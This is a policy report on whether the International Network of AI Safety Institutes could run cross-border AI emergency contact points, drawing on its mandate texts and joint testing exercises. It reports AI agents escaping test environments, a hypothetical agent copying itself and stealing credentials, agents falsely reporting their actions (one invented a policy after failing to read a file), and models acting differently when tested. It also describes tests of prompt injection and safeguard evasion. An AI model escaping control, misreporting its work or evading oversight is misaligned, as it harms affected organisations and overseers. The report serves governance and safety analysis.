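# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a home for AI emergency contact points

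## What an AI emergency contact point does, and what the Network is

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) brings together government bodies that test advanced AI models. Its members, nine countries and the European Union, founded it in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its work so far is scientific. The question is whether it could also take on the practical job of running contact points that governments can reach at any hour when an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm across borders.

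GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) describes how, in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) escaped testing environments and broke into outside organisations. No international AI body had the job of passing on a warning. Jon Truby had already argued in a December 2025 TIME essay, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, that every country should name an AI emergency contact point open day and night. Governments have since begun separate efforts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans in September 2026 for an incident line with China. A month later, Singapore's prime minister proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, though EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border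 AI Incident Reports* (2026) gives no timetable for it. Somebody would have to keep a list of national contact points, and the Network is an obvious candidate because many governments have placed the people who understand these models in its member institutes.

### Alerts and reports

An *AI emergency* here is an event in which an AI system causes or is about to cause serious harm across borders, and in which a delay of hours or days matters. A *contact point* is a named office in each state, reachable at all hours, that receives alerts from abroad and passes them to people who can act. An *alert* is a short message written before the facts are complete, and it may turn out to be wrong. An *incident report* is a fuller account written later, for investigation and learning.

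Alerts and reports are easily confused, and existing law does not clearly separate them. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A notice that arrives on day 15 is an incident report. The 24-hour notice is closer to an alert, but a day is a long time to wait if an AI agent is operating in someone's network without permission.

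*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives a Cold War example of a government system built for speed. The United States set up CRITIC in 1959 to carry urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. The National Security Agency ran an automated network that delivered each cable to all its recipients at once and overrode less urgent traffic. CRITIC operated within one government, which is much easier than running a line between several.

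*Triage* is the quick decision whether an alert is credible, how serious it is and who must hear of it. *Escalation* means passing the alert up to officials or ministers with the power to act, or across to other states. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents into three outcomes: "escalate" where states must coordinate, "alert" where sharing information or lending help is enough, and "discard" where no international response is necessary. The paper's "alert" is a judgement about an incident, whereas the alert defined above is a message that has to go out before anyone has made such a judgement.

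### One imagined alert

Suppose that at 11.40 on a Friday night in July, an engineer at an AI company in California sees in the logs of a training run that an agent has left its test environment and copied itself to rented servers the company does not control. The agent has also obtained working passwords for a firm in Lisbon, where it is 7.40 on Saturday morning. The firm remotely operates pumps for water utilities in Portugal and Brazil. Nobody has been harmed yet.

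The engineer might easily have noticed nothing. A company that reviews its logs only after the fact would learn of the escape weeks later. The Lisbon firm would see a strange login, or later a stopped pump, with nothing to suggest that an AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues describe a class of incidents like this, in which the developer observes the dangerous event but cannot see the damage because it happens in other people's systems.

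The company ought to tell its own government now, but Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. In their judgement, no breakout up to the end of November 2026 had clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours from the start of 2027, but with essentially the same definition. These definitions mostly require that harm has already been done. As Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts only if death, injury or property damage follows. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but again mostly once there is harm to report. The managers in California might decide that the involvement of water pumps means an imminent risk to life, which would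 give them until Saturday night to notify the state. They might equally decide that nothing reportable has happened yet and wait for their own inquiry to finish.

If they call Washington at once, it will be nearly three in the morning there, and someone will have to decide whether the report is credible, how bad things could get, and which countries need to know. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that domestic detection, classification and response have to come before international coordination. This seems right, because a government that cannot sort its own warnings has little useful information to send abroad.

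Rules can help the duty officer decide what to escalate. Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation for three kinds of event, whether or not harm has followed: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a state to notify it of even a single case of smallpox. The Lisbon case would qualify as loss of control. But rules can also miss serious events. When the same researchers applied their full set of eight criteria to ten incidents, five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard", and one of the discards was an alleged terrorist plot involving ricin. They were testing their own criteria on paper, with time to think, so a duty officer at three in the morning would probably do worse.

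Next, the duty officer has to send the alert abroad. The officer may be holding a company's trade secrets, intelligence, or evidence for a criminal case, and may have no authority to send any of it to a foreign government until a lawyer or a minister agrees. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a former humanitarian relief worker, treats this kind of problem as more institutional than technical, and raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. Even the CRITIC precedent has this kind of problem. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, an AI version would have to let government contractors issue warnings too.

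An alert does little good if nobody is watching the inbox it reaches. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this happened in Australia in September 2026, when OpenAI's warning about a breached government website sat for almost 36 hours. The person who picks up in Lisbon also has to believe the call, even though an attacker might ring on a Saturday, claim to speak for the US government and ask for a water contractor to cut off its own control system.

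If staff at the Portuguese contact point believe the warning, they call the firm, the national cybersecurity agency and the ministry in charge of water. The firm changes its passwords and switches the pumps to manual control. Meanwhile, the Portuguese staff need to know which accounts the agent holds and whether it will try again if the firm locks it out. Only the developer can answer those questions, so the line has to allow communication in both directions.

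This stage can fail because officials lack either information or the power to act on it. TIME reported in September 2025 on a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, which found that the British government lacked the emergency powers it would need in an AI-enabled disaster. The think tank wanted officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models. Without such powers, an official who receives an alert may be unable to act on it. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, considers emergency back-channels between decision-makers critical in any crisis, and says the personal contacts and regular meetings of existing technical networks help make a crisis response possible.

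Brazil, whose utilities depend on the same firm, has no seat in the Network, and Portugal has one only through the European Union. An alert sent only to the Network's members would reach Brazil late or by chance.

### The six requirements

Each of these failures points to something that a working system of contact points must have.

1. *Round-the-clock reach.* A named office in each state answers an alert within minutes, at any hour of any day, and has a second channel in case the main one is down. Without this the Lisbon alert waits until Monday.
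2. *Technical judgement.* People on duty, or on call within the hour, can work out from logs and from the developer's account whether an AI system is behind the event and how much worse it could get. An office without them will either forward everything or sit on the one message that counts.
3. *Authority to share.* The office may send an alert abroad on its own decision, including material that a company or another agency regards as confidential, because waiting for clearance can use up the hours in which the alert is of any use.
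4. *Links to developers and crisis officials.* The office can reach, at any hour, both the people at the developer who can stop the system and the officials at home who can protect its targets. A contact point has no pumps or servers of its own, so whatever it achieves it achieves through them.
5. *Coverage of the states that matter.* The list takes in the states whose companies build frontier models and the states where harm is likely to land, whether or not they are allies, since an agent on rented servers can reach targets in any of them.
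6. *Trust.* The sender can rely on the receiver not to leak the alert or exploit the weakness it reveals, and the receiver can rely on the alert being genuine. A government that doubts the other side will hold its warning back, or ignore the one it gets.

Reach, judgement, authority and links are properties of a single office, while coverage and trust belong to the whole set of offices. A *host* would help with those last two. It is the body that keeps the list of contact points, runs the channel, sets the format of the messages and holds drills. A host could also recognise that incidents in different countries are connected, which no single state would. If one agent affected a single small firm in each of six countries, six duty officers might each discard the case, and only somebody with all six messages would see that it was one event. Gomez and colleagues recommend assessing incidents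 together when they share a root cause, as EU rules for banks already require for computer failures.

Hosting the list of contact points and serving as a contact point are separate jobs. The Network could keep the list even if a country such as Portugal named its cybersecurity agency as its contact point. One of the Network's institutes could also serve as a national contact point on a list that another organisation kept.

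### The institutes and their Network

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that gives a government its own technical staff to examine the most advanced AI models. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three functions for such institutes: research, testing models before release, and guidance for government and industry. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) adds that the British, American and Japanese institutes, which make up its first wave, have no regulatory powers, a limit that matters a good deal in emergencies.

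AI safety institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to bring together its work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the first in a series of international meetings on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. All three focused on safety evaluations, which test how a model behaves and what it can do in areas such as cyberattack or biological misuse. Araujo and colleagues put British funding in 2024 at around £100 million, with dozens of researchers, and American funding at $10 million, with about a dozen staff. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American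 one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Network's ten members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. The Network grew out of a statement of intent signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed it and looked like potential members, but according to CSIS, the US government confirmed that September that Kenya would take the last place instead. The membership has not changed since.

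The Network's members are different kinds of bodies. The EU's representative is its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the European think tank CFG, identifies the Office as the only regulator among the bodies it examined. Singapore built its institute out of an existing research centre, while Britain and America started new ones. According to the survey, the British institute belonged to the science and technology ministry, the American one to the federal standards agency NIST, and the Japanese one to an agency for promoting information technology. None of the parent bodies in the survey was an interior ministry or an emergency service. This need not rule an institute out as a contact point, but the institute would have to build its links to crisis officials.

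The Network is a forum where these technical bodies meet and compare methods. In their founding mission statement, which appears on a Canadian government page, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members call themselves "technical organisations". AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that when the members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just completed guidance for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping proper logs. They planned more work of this kind, with particular attention to agents. The Network is neither a regulator nor an operations centre with staff on shift. The AI Office's powers come from EU law and apply only to the EU's market. In 2026 Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published a call for a standing Rapid Response Network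 among the institutes, described as "a new operational layer", which would still have to be built.

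## The Network's mandate, from its founding statement to its change of name

An emergency role for the Network would need some basis in what its members have agreed to do together. Four main texts set that out. None is a treaty, and only the oldest mentions incidents.

### The founding texts

The oldest statement of the Network's mandate comes from the AI summit in Seoul, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued two linked documents on 21 May 2024. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they pledged to encourage cooperation among safety institutes, research programmes and other institutions, "including supervisory bodies", so they had regulators in mind from the start. In its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published the same day, they declared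 a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and listed steps that they "may" take toward a common scientific understanding of AI safety. Most of these steps are typical laboratory work, such as joint evaluations, common data sets and the exchange of information about models, but one is "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents".

This phrase is the best textual support for an emergency role, but it is weak. Monitoring could mean a database that someone updates once a month. The statement does not oblige a government that learns of an incident to tell another government, and the word "may" makes even the monitoring optional. The phrase does have some political weight because leaders agreed to it, and a prime minister can tell a ministry to answer its phone at night, which the director of a testing institute cannot do.

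The institutes themselves issued the second text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, exactly six months after the first. The members planned to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work towards common practices for testing it, find shared ways to interpret the tests, and include countries at all levels of development. Each of these four priorities begins with "We plan" and is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement contains nothing on incidents, alerts, emergencies, deadlines, money or confidentiality.

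A determined advocate could still argue that the founding statement leaves room for emergency contact points, because the members affirmed the Seoul statement, including its phrase about monitoring, and called their four priorities a first step. But they also agreed to work "in line with our mandates", which probably matters more, because joining the Network does not authorise an institute to send a company's secrets abroad if its own government has not done so.

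The case for a network included the risk of cross-border emergencies. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argued for closer cooperation partly because a cybersecurity breach in one region could have cascading effects worldwide, but the Network's members chose to start with research.

They also started without settling how the Network would run. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, a fact sheet for the San Francisco meeting, the United States became the first chair, and governance, structure and the frequency of meetings were still under discussion. The fact sheet also lists more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, the largest sum ever associated with the Network, but none of it was for a common budget. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for a programme at its own institute, Australia promised about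 $1.4 million a year through its national science agency, and charities and an industry-backed fund also contributed. The American contribution of $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the US government closed in 2025.

### A new name and a narrower purpose

The change of US administration in January 2025 put the Network's future in doubt. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, thought the Network was in less danger than it appeared, as Yoo reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says* (2025). The members had held all their planned events at the Paris summit that February and agreed to meet again in July.

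By the time the Network's members met in Vancouver, the British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and the American one had dropped "safety" from its own. Somebody proposed changing the Network's name too, but some members opposed this and the proposal failed, Kim said in an interview for Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025). The members still agreed to keep working together, although their governments' policies were diverging.

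The opposition lasted less than five months. The members adopted the present name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, and Kim confirmed that they did so after British-led calls for a change, according to Yoo's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (2025). In the UK government's announcement of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members commit to redoubling their focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. Like the mission statement, the announcement does not mention incidents, alerts or emergencies.

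The significance of the new name is easy to overstate, since the membership stayed the same and testing and research had dominated the Network's work from the beginning. The announcement does not rule out new tasks. Still, a proposal to exchange emergency warnings would have fitted easily into a network for AI safety, whose members wrote in 2024 of minimising harm. Its sponsors would now first have to explain why the subject belongs in a network for measurement, evaluation and science.

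The timing is also odd, because the institutes' work was moving closer to emergencies. In *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025), Yoo reported that Kim had described the institutes in October 2025 as turning from hypothetical threats posed by the models towards malicious uses of AI. The staff who study such misuse are the people a duty officer would want to reach, but their governments had given the institutes a common agenda about something else.

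At San Diego, Britain also took over leadership of the Network from the United States, with the title of Network Coordinator instead of chair. The announcement describes the role only in general terms, as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* is more specific, committing the institute to lead the drafting of best-practice documents as coordinator "in 2026". The published descriptions present the coordinator as a convener and editor. None gives it the power to call an urgent meeting, collect information from other members or speak for them, and none names a coordinator for 2027.

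The announcements also mention no secretariat, budget or voting rule. The failed attempt in Vancouver to rename the Network suggests that the members decide by consensus, or at least that a few objections can stop a proposal. Outsiders have proposed designs for the Network. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* includes a small permanent secretariat and tiers of membership for countries without a full institute, but the members have announced neither.

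### What the members produced in 2026

In February 2026, the members published their first joint document under the new name, a list of eight areas of agreement about evaluations and five open questions. One of the open questions was what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. It concerned test methods and results, which someone can review for weeks before publication. Whoever sends an alert about an AI agent loose in a water contractor's systems would have to make the same decision immediately.

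Canada's institute addressed the question in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by members. According to AISI's summary, the post advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible but to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test data on biological or cyber weapons. This is sensible advice for public reports, but it does not help an official decide whether to share those details with another government in confidence.

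The fourth text accompanied the Seoul meeting of July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside organisations that run automated tests of AI models, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. Much of it covers the details of experimental method. It recommends, for instance, that evaluators adjust their prompts on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the test questions and keep most of the remainder unseen for the final score, so that they do not tune a model to the test. It also recommends checking automatic marking against human judgement and reading transcripts for signs that a model has cheated.

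Some of this would be useful in an emergency. The members recommend keeping complete logs of a model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its test environment, along with its exact version and settings. They also define terms such as "agent", "sandboxing" and "transcript". If the engineer in California and the analyst called in for Lisbon followed the same conventions, they would understand each other faster. The members also warn that a model may behave differently when it detects cues that it is being tested, which anyone judging a developer's assurances ought to know.

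But the guidance omits much of the technical judgement a contact point needs. The members left out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how likely a model is to behave in a given way. They also left out the interpretation of results, although shared interpretation was one of their priorities in 2024. They may cover these subjects later, and agents are next on their list. The document has no procedure for a tester who discovers something dangerous, and it doesn't mention alerts.

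The United States was clearly taking part in this work in the first months of 2026. CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting, and on 13 February its parent agency, NIST, published *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which looked ahead to further talks at the AI summit in India. The announcement took a national tone, stating that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and that its participation was meant to reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The evidence for July is less direct. AISI's account of the Seoul meeting includes the United States among the Network's members but does not list who attended. American work certainly shaped the guidance, which relies throughout on NIST's draft on benchmark tests and refers readers to a joint British and American paper on reading logs.

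The Network's last public sign of activity seems to be from 24 July 2026, when Australia publicised the new guidance in its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). No later announcement by the Network has been found, even though the Medicare breach in Australia, a member state, was disclosed that autumn. The institutes may well have discussed the breach privately, but if so, they did it without a published procedure.

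### What the missing treaty would mean on a Friday night

A treaty creates obligations between states under international law, whereas the Network's members have only statements of intent. The earlier case of the duty officer in Washington and the Lisbon alert shows the difference.

Members of the Network have no obligation to warn each other. The Network has no equivalent of the World Health Organization's smallpox rule, so a member that stays silent about an escaped AI agent, or waits five days to report it, breaks no commitment. Most governments would probably want to warn an ally anyway, but without an obligation they might hold back if a warning would embarrass a national company or expose an intelligence source.

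If the officer wants to send the alert, nothing in the Network's texts protects its contents. A treaty can require recipients to keep a message confidential and limit how they use it. Without one, each recipient applies its own law on official secrets, public access to documents and evidence in court, and the officer has to guess how ten sets of rules will apply to a company's data. Two governments can settle this between themselves, and members seem to prefer working in pairs on sensitive subjects. In January 2026 about 30 researchers at South Korea's institute spent four days with 11 Americans, some of them from CAISI, discussing how AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US State Department organised the exchange outside the Network, according to Korea AISI (2026). Canada and South Korea signed a memorandum of understanding that July, as Khan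 reported in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (2026). But ten members make 45 pairs, so covering the whole Network this way would be slow.

Passing on alerts also carries a risk of liability. International organisations founded by treaty usually have immunity, which shields their staff and files from national courts. The Network has no treaty to provide this, and its coordinator is an office of the British government. If the alert were false and the Lisbon firm shut down its pumps for a weekend, the firm might sue whoever passed the message on, and a court might order the coordinator to hand over its records. Even a small risk of this would make lawyers want to read alerts before they go out.

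No one is required to pay for an emergency contact point. Staffing a single desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. The Network has no announced budget to hire them, so its members would have to lend their own staff. CSIS noted in 2024 that the OECD, the international standards body ISO and other forums were already competing for the time of the few officials who understand AI governance.

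Finally, a member can in effect leave by no longer attending. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not list Kenya among those represented in Vancouver, though Kenya was still a member afterwards. Missing one scientific meeting does little harm, but an emergency contact number that nobody answers is more serious, because the sender may believe that the warning has arrived.

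### The case for staying informal

Informality helps the Network act quickly, as its history suggests. It launched in San Francisco six months after the Seoul statement, and by then three institutes had completed a joint test. A treaty usually takes years to negotiate and ratify, while the latest AI models can be out of date within months. The members could exchange the names and numbers of duty officers at their next meeting without parliamentary approval. They could also try out a message format, hold a drill and drop whatever failed.

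An informal body can also survive political changes that might end a formal one. The US administration that founded the Network lost power within months. Its successor disliked the language of AI safety but stayed in the Network, and the members eventually changed the name. The United States might have left if a treaty had set out the original purpose. An informal network can also gain a treaty later, as the police network that handles urgent cybercrime requests did.

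This argument seems persuasive for the list, the message format and the drills. It is weaker for the authority to share, because an informal agreement among institutes cannot change the laws under which each of them works. Any government could pass a law or issue an order allowing its own contact point to send alerts abroad, without waiting for a treaty. A treaty would require all the parties to do so, and to keep doing so after an election.

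The speed argument also depends on every member agreeing. A few members held up a new name for months, and they would have far more reason to hesitate over an emergency role, which brings costs and legal risk. Members could also abandon such a role as quickly as they set it up.

Political backing might come from the G20 instead. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to secure international guardrails against loss of control of AI, if the United States and China join in. G20 leaders could ask the Network to keep a contact list, which would give the institutes something closer to the political authority of the Seoul statement. The institutes would still need their own governments' permission to share what they know.

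### Who can make a company talk

Before a contact point can warn anyone abroad, it has to learn what has happened, usually from a developer. Members differ sharply in their ability to find out. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* explains that most institutes, though not all, lack regulatory powers, including those of Britain, the United States and Japan.

The European Union is the clear exception, because its AI Office can enforce the AI Act's requirement that companies with the most capable models report serious incidents. For ordinary testing, the Network's guidance recommends that evaluators consider whether results hold up outside the test, while the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to show that they do.

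South Korea lies somewhere in between. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in early 2026, has an article on the national institute. Slides by Korea AISI (2025) quote the article's opening, which refers to protecting people's lives, bodies and property from risks connected with AI. The article gives the institute a firmer basis than an ordinary policy announcement would, and emergency work might fit within its stated purpose. But the opening words concern the science minister and do not settle whether the institute itself can compel a company to report an incident. In practice the institute has also relied on consent. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on safety assessments in high-risk sectors, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety*.

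New Kerala (2026) reported that OpenAI already had agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. These three institutes get information from inside companies mainly through such agreements. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to sign one, or sign it and interpret it narrowly. But they can also lead to earlier warnings, because an engineer who works with an institute every month may call it about something strange in the logs long before the company's lawyers would accept that anything reportable had happened.

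A company might be less candid if it expected the institute to pass the news to the Network. Suppose the California company calls UK AISI on Friday night, and the British staff want to alert every member, including the EU's AI Office. The company's lawyer would ask whether a hurried and perhaps mistaken message could appear later in an enforcement case, and would advise saying as little as possible until someone answered. The company might ask the British staff not to tell the EU, which in this case would mean not telling Lisbon.

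A company selling in Europe has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so it gains little by hiding them once people have been hurt or systems damaged. But the legal duty mostly begins with harm, and the agent in the example has only obtained some passwords. The company can still lawfully keep quiet during the hours when a warning would do the most good.

The EU could reduce the problem by naming a different office as its contact point, perhaps one responsible for cybersecurity. It could also separate the AI Office's safety unit, which contributes to the Network's series of posts, from the staff who bring cases, and restrict the use of alerts as evidence. The EU would have to make that restriction itself. A promise from the Network would not be enough for the company's lawyer, because the Network's members cannot waive EU law on the AI Office's behalf.

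## The joint testing exercises and what they show about working together

The Network's members know each other mainly from testing the same AI models and comparing results. They ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, and Singapore and South Korea later ran another together. Each time, staff in different countries had to use a model's logs to agree on what it had done. Analysts would have to do the same in an AI emergency, but in hours instead of weeks.

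### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in October and November 2024, in time to present it at the Network's launch in San Francisco. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, on public benchmarks for school mathematics, reading comprehension and ability in fourteen languages. Their experts met once a week. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy for the model. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

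Singapore's team found that the model answered 89.9 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly, while the British team found 94.8 per cent and the American team 96.4, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The gap was wider on the reading test, where the American score was more than nine points above the British one. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason before answering.

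The pilot is good evidence that the institutes can settle a technical disagreement by sharing their files. It was also an easy case, because the model and the questions were public and nobody needed legal approval to send logs to Singapore.

### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise. A first account, presented in Paris in February 2025, also listed Japan and Britain as leaders (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). All ten members except the United States took part, and they published a full report in June.

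The network's members tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore's staff ran the tests in every language, Japan and Australia repeated some on their own systems, and people at each institute read the answers in the languages they knew. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. In some languages, including Malay and Cantonese, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions.

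The exercise gave the members a working list of colleagues who can read a model's output in languages that few AI testers know. A duty officer in London with logs in Kiswahili would now know whom to ask in Nairobi. The exercise also showed that human annotators sometimes changed their verdicts when they reread the same prompt.

### Agents

The same nine members ran the third exercise and published the results at their Vancouver meeting in July 2025, five months after the Paris presentation. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other part, on hacking.

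For the first part, the members gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file storage. Some tasks were explicit requests to do something harmful. Others involved a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or an innocent request that could cause accidental harm, such as posting a set of tweets when one included a password. The larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases and the smaller one in about 23 per cent (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). These figures come from single runs, so they are only a rough guide.

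The Canadian team's work on Farsi is closer to what a contact point would need. On the tasks about sensitive information, the smaller agent looked safer in Farsi than in English. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the agents were often failing to operate the tools, and they expected safety to get worse as the models' Farsi improved. An official who receives an alert would need someone who can tell whether an agent behaved safely or just failed to operate its tools, since an agent that failed that way may well succeed on its next attempt.

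The members also had two language models mark the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with human markers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and the models were usually more lenient. For example, they marked a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Current models would very likely do better than these, which are at least a year and a half old, but the human markers also disagreed with each other at times, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

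In the hacking part, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models as agents on 119 security puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the amount of text the agents could produce led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13 per cent of one agent's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's, so the tests may have made both look weaker than they were. An automated scan also flagged false or unjustified statements by the agents in about 95 per cent of failed runs and nearly half of successful ones. Anyone reconstructing an incident would therefore have to check an agent's account of its actions against the system's records.

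In the report's main analysis, Model E did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while Model F hardly changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary on its website, repeats the swap. This does no harm in a paper about methods, but a similar mix-up in an alert could lead an engineer to shut down the wrong system, even if the people who wrote the alert were competent and knew each other well.

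The United States is not listed among the participants, although the hacking tests relied on code from CAISI. American staff have kept working on the Network's guidance, but they have recently had less practice in joint testing than their colleagues in Kenya or France. That is a weakness for any emergency role, because an alert about a frontier model would often start with an American company.

### Two institutes, one test, different scores

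The Network does not seem to have run an exercise of its own in 2026, but South Korea and Singapore finished a bilateral one in January. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) explained in a fuller report in June that the two countries chose to study leaks during routine office work because the Network's agent exercise had shown that agents struggle with sensitive data even when not under attack.

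The two institutes agreed on 11 scenarios, such as an agent handling refunds or preparing a new employee's first day. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with three models, for 660 runs in total. The best model completed 39 per cent of its tasks both correctly and safely in Singapore's runs, but only 8 per cent in South Korea's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software connecting each model to its tools. Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order.

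This result is more worrying for emergencies than the gap in the pilot, because the two institutes had designed the test together and still got very different scores. If two governments each tried to reproduce an escaped agent's behaviour overnight, one might tell its ministers that the agent was dangerous and the other that it was mostly harmless, and both would have evidence. A system of contact points would need a rule on whose assessment to act on until the experts had compared their set-ups. The more cautious assessment seems the obvious choice, at least for the first day.

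One incident from the same exercise shows why logs need careful reading. An agent tried to open a file containing the company's rules on sharing data and got an error. It reported that it had read the file, and it then invented a policy and followed it.

### What pairs of institutes share

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This required far more trust than the Network's exercises, because the models were still company secrets.

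Events in September 2026 showed how much Britain's access to new models depended on Washington. The US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

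The US government reversed the request in October, Reuters reported, citing the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. For part of that time, the UK AI Security Institute had also paused its own riskiest hacking tests after an incident (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

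The American government might well have passed on an urgent alert during those 17 days, because a request to hold back a model does not prohibit warnings. But the agent in the Lisbon example escaped from a training run, so it would probably rely on an unreleased model. If British staff had never seen that model, they could do little more than repeat what the company told them.

Shared software is a more durable link between the institutes, because no government can easily withdraw it. UK AISI's testing program, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. Several other national institutes have adopted it, as have independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere. During the agent exercise, British staff suggested code to translate different models' records into Inspect's standard categories, such as messages and tool calls. An analyst who knows those categories can follow a colleague's log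 quickly. In a real incident, however, the logs would come from the developer's and the victim's systems, and someone would have to convert them first.

Britain and Canada have gone further in sharing secret information. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, the two governments will improve how they share information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reporting where appropriate. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Five Eyes channels already carry secret information, a large advantage in an emergency, but six of the Network's ten members, including the European Union, do not belong to the Five Eyes.

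### Who has the people and the models

Members bring very different resources to this work. The British and American figures below are Araujo and colleagues' estimates for 2024. The South Korean figure covers one research programme, not the institute's whole budget. Comparable figures for other members are hard to find.
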